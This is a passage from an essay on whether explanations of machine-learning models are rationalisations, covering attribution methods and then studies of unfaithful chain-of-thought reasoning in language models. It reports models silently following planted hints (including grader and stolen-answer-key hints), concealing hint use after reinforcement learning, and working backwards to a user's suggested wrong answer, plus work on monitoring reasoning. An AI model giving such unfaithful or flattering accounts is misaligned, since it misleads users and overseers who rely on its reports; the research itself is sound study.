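The disagreement between methods shows that "importance" isn't one clear idea, but each method can still have a clear interpretation. The mean and median of a list of incomes also differ, and Bordt and colleagues rightly treat both as useful. Leave-one-out measures how far the output falls when we reset one input. A Shapley value also has a clear interpretation, but few loan applicants want to know an average over orders of switching inputs on.

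On this account, a list of attributions can become a rationalisation only when someone reads it as a reason. People can misread a mean in a similar way. "The average income here is £60,000" may be true of a street with one millionaire and many poor households, but it would be wrong to conclude that the typical household is comfortable. Similarly, "income has a Shapley value of −12 relative to the average applicant" may be correct, but "we refused you because of your income" is a further claim that may be false. The paper compares this with p-values, which scientists often misread as the probability that a hypothesis is true, even though p-values have a precise definition and researchers are trained to use them.

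### Can an explanation miss a reason that doesn't exist?

The two best-known criticisms of post-hoc explanations conflict. Babic and Cohen object that explanations fail to reveal the actual reasons for a decision, which assumes that there are some. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that for complicated models a "true internal reason" generally doesn't exist. If that is right, an explanation of such a model can't be a rationalisation in the psychologist's sense, because there is no true reason for it to misreport. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did only because something else had affected their choices.

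Each criticism is right about different claims. Bordt and colleagues support theirs by pointing out that there is no mathematically unique way to say how much each feature contributed. That is a good argument about how to divide credit among features, but it doesn't show that there are no facts about why a model produced an output. The program that reads x₁, finds that it is 1, and stops without reading x₂ has a true internal reason for its output, even though Shapley values split the credit equally.

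Nisbett and Wilson could show that position affected the shoppers' choices without working out what fraction of a choice was due to position. In the same way, if changing only an applicant's race would have reversed a refusal, a bank that denies any role for race in its notice has misreported a definite fact, whether or not race has a well-defined share of the score.

There may be no fact about how much of x₁·x₂ is due to each input. If we tell Lewontin's mortar-mixer that he built 40% of the wall, we aren't hiding the true percentage from him, because there isn't one. The figure is a convention if we state the rule behind it. If we present it as a discovery about the wall, we make a different mistake from the shoppers', because we invent a quantity instead of misreporting one.

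### A test for rationalisation

The two psychology experiments suggest a test. "I chose this pair for its finer knit" implies that the shopper would probably have chosen the same pair in another position, and the percentages suggest otherwise. The people with swapped photographs gave reasons that followed the picture in their hands. They would presumably have said much the same if they had really chosen it. So we can ask two things about an explanation:

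- Does it correctly predict the effects of new interventions, meaning changes that nobody used to produce it?
- Would the same procedure have given a different explanation if the computation had been different in the relevant way?

We need to ask both questions. Suppose a program prints "income" as the reason for every refusal by every lender. For a lender that scores only income, this correctly predicts that changing the other entries on an application won't help. But the program would also have printed "income" for a lender that scores only postcodes, so it was right by luck. A program that reverses the sign of every correct attribution has the opposite problem, because its output depends on how the lender scores applications but has the wrong sign.

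The test applies to claims, so we first have to state what an explanation means. Removing x₁ would reduce the output to zero, so "x₁ contributed half of the product" doesn't describe the effect of removing x₁. If people use the statement only as a convention for dividing credit, and predict nothing from it, it neither passes nor fails the test. If someone takes it to mean that x₁ could account for half the output without x₂, it fails.

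We also have to decide how to read a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of a picture that a method ranks as important, before we can test it. Suppose a hospital takes a bright area over a tag on an X-ray to mean that the network relied on the tag. Covering the tag should then change the diagnosis. When Shah and colleagues covered a meaningless pattern that their networks' gradients had highlighted, almost no predictions changed. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps often highlighted a tag almost as strongly for networks that did not use it. Under the hospital's reading, such maps fail on both questions. A gradient map can pass if we read it as showing which pixels would move the logit most when changed slightly, but a radiologist is unlikely to read it that way.

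A surrogate, a simple model built to imitate another, can predict the effect of a change correctly in some cases and wrongly in others. The law school's line correctly predicts the effect of better grades for applicants with scores around 165, but not for those with 175. A surrogate's accuracy also depends on how it was fitted. One fitted only to the clerk's records could give weight to the blue T-shirt and wrongly predict that changing the shirt would affect the decision. Rudin's surrogate that used race to explain a model of re-arrest fails in the same way.

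Even a surrogate that predicts a model's outputs perfectly would fit any other program that computes the same function equally well. It can therefore describe how the model's outputs respond to its inputs, but not the steps between them.

A circuit is a claim about the steps a network takes to reach its output, so testing it has to include interventions inside the network. If a Claude model got from Dallas to Austin by first identifying Texas, replacing its Texas features with California ones should make it answer "Sacramento", which it did. To check whether the procedure finds steps that aren't there, researchers could apply it to a network that had memorised the link from Dallas to Austin without representing the state. If they still found a Texas step, the original finding would be weak evidence that the Claude model used one. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps fail this kind of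 test, because the researchers also found the same algorithm in networks with random weights when they used them.

Several circuits can each be sufficient for the same output, as in the XOR network. Someone who reports that one of them is sufficient is not rationalising, but she would need further tests on the intact network to claim that this is the one the network used.

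## Explanations that a model writes about itself

If you ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, it will write a reason, much as the shoppers gave reasons when the experimenters asked about the stockings. The word "rationalisation" fits these reasons more literally than it fits a heatmap or a Shapley value, because the system that produced the output states them in sentences.

### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two groups of features worked in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed that its last digit was 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The attribution graph for that conversation had the same two pathways.

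The model's description is partly right, because part of the network does combine the 6 and the 9. Comparing outputs wouldn't expose the error, since the school method also gives 95. But the model would presumably have written the same description if it had memorised the answer, so the description fails the second question in the test for rationalisation.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carried the 1, and the loss rewards the model for predicting their words regardless of how it adds. Training shaped the adding circuit in whatever way produced correct sums. The loss doesn't compare the explanation with the circuit, and neither does the reward for correct final answers that later training often uses.

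### Text that comes before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. A language model produces one token at a time and takes each new token as further input, so this text can affect the answer. If q is the question, c the reasoning and a the answer, then

p(a | q) = Σ_c p(c | q) · p(a | q, c)

The last factor depends on c, so different reasoning can lead to a different answer. It also depends on q, so something in the question can affect the answer without passing through the reasoning. The question also affects which reasoning the model writes, through the other factor, p(c | q).

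A model's written reasoning can affect its answer without mentioning what led the model to write that reasoning. Suppose a user says she favours option B, and the model writes three arguments for B, none of which mention her preference, and then chooses B. If deleting the arguments would change the answer, then they affected it. But if she had favoured C, the model might have written three arguments for C instead.

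Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and recorded the answer the model would give at that point. If the answer has stopped changing, the remaining sentences probably didn't produce it. They add that such reasoning can still be faithful, which seems right, because a network could carry out some steps internally and then write them down.

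Many researchers skip such tests. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they showed models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), then asked a new question. In another, the user suggested an answer. Both biases shifted the models' answers, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned them. The suggested answer reduced accuracy the most, by about 36 percentage points for one model on a set of reasoning tasks.

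In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

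*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight (downloadable) models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one, and used two methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search classified the clear cases, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

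| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key words and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data give it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

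With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Reasoning that mentions the opinion and then argues for the same option on other grounds would pass a keyword search, but a judge might classify it as not depending on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in the earlier test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The percentages clearly depend on the test as well as the model, though both studies found that omissions are common.

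Some of the changed answers may also have nothing to do with the hint. In a sixth condition, Young only reordered the options so that the target came first, and models still switched to the target 186 times. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row also happened by chance, and the reasoning rightly didn't mention the hint in those cases, the acknowledgement rate for the other 464 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The same correction would hardly affect the last row.

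Users who see only the final reply learn much less. In a rougher count based on key words alone, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. This gap is weak evidence for Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, because a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, give a clearer example of a mismatch. A model wrote in its reasoning that its result wasn't among the options and might contain a mistake, but its reply presented option A as the correct answer based on the information provided.

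*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is right if we read the reasoning only as a list of steps that led to the answer, since the three arguments for B may really have led the model to B. But a user would probably also conclude that her own opinion made no difference, which would be false. The bank misled its applicant in the same way when it truthfully cited income but didn't mention the postcode.

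### Opposite questions, same answer

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and collected ten responses to each question. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair.

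When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and also answered "no". Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

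A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of up to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more ambiguous questions.

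These figures don't measure how often reasoning is unfaithful in general. A model that recalled the right answer and then invented a derivation would get both questions right, so it would not be counted. Some of the counted pairs may also not be rationalisations. Changing the wording might change which facts the model recalls, and its reasoning could then accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model kept the same facts and changed its argument. They also found traces of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

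### When the steps do the work

Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its internal features. The model had to find the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it was using the square root of 64. The attribution graph showed that it did get its answer that way.

On a harder problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it had no way to calculate the cosine directly. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The graph showed the model working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 moved its response away from 0.8.

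The researchers then changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the reasoning changed to reach each new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model still found that the square root of 64 is 8. This is the kind of evidence that the test for rationalisation requires, because it shows how the text and the answer respond to a change in the supposed cause. The evidence covers only a few prompts, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

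A model needs its written steps more on harder tasks. It has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive operations it can perform before it produces a token. In a long enough calculation, it has to write down intermediate results to use them later.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that the model Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% on maths problems with written reasoning and 2% without it. When classifying texts as positive or negative, it scored 79% with reasoning and 3% without. The maths result is plausible, but guessing between two options should give a score of around 50%, so 3% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The researchers tried several prompt formats and concluded that format wasn't the cause, but an inability to reason wouldn't explain a score so far below chance.

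Even on hard problems, a model may not reach its answer through the steps it writes. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Its written work for n = 2 consisted of one failed example, followed by a claim to have examined the constraints carefully. It then ruled out every n from 2 upwards and gave the correct answer, n = 1, though nothing it had written justified that conclusion.

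In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR examines the more practical question of whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor it. Its experiments suggest that it might. METR recommends treating the text as a scratchpad that the model uses rather than as a story about its reasoning. The text can reveal misbehaviour without explaining the motive, but it is less useful for monitoring if the model could do the same work without writing it down.

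### Can a model report on its own computation?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model can't explain its own output. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text. It has no access to the weights, activations or training data behind its earlier answer, so Sarkar thinks an accurate report is theoretically impossible. He calls these texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to explain, and recommends that chatbots attach a warning to them. In one of his examples, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a legal case it had invented was real, and it replied that the case was real.

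The warning is sensible, but the argument for impossibility is too strong. When a transformer writes an explanation, its attention layers can draw on the hidden states it computed for the earlier text, which contain some information about how it reached the answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses that information.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one in control runs without an injection. Adding the pattern for "bread" could make the model more likely to say "bread" without any self-monitoring, so the stronger evidence is that it reported something unusual before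 it named the concept. Still, the model usually failed to notice the injection, and a report of an artificial disturbance is much easier to verify than an explanation of an ordinary answer.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing attributions in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options, such as apartments, using a random weight for each attribute. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy, although their training examples contained only choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually care about. Training the models to report their weights made their reports more accurate, including reports about other decisions.

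Training can also make models disclose hints. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Turpin and others that reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. A model could achieve this by mentioning every hint, so a complete test also has to check whether it claims to have been influenced by hints that had no effect.

### Credit for explaining

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes three things a language model might do with a person's decision: predict it, give a plausible rationale for it, and explain it. For example, a model may correctly predict which gamble someone will take and say that she dislikes losses. This shows that it can predict her choice and offer a sensible reason, but not that it has explained the choice, because a system that predicted it by other means and then added some textbook psychology would do equally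 well.

Wang says that before researchers treat a model's account of itself as an explanation, they should specify what it is supposed to identify, such as sensitivity to losses. They should then find evidence that a model couldn't match if it were only rationalising, perhaps by reframing the gains and losses, and limit the claim to the situations they tested.

The same standard works for a model's account of itself. Claude's description of carrying the 1 is a plausible rationale, because many people add that way, but it doesn't explain how the model added. "Exoplanation" is a fair name for it. The name doesn't suit the reasoning about the square root of 64, which came before the answer and helped produce it. That reasoning meets Wang's standard for the prompt that Lindsey and colleagues tested. We can't assume the same of everything the model writes before an answer, because its reasoning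 about the cosine looked just as orderly but didn't meet the standard.
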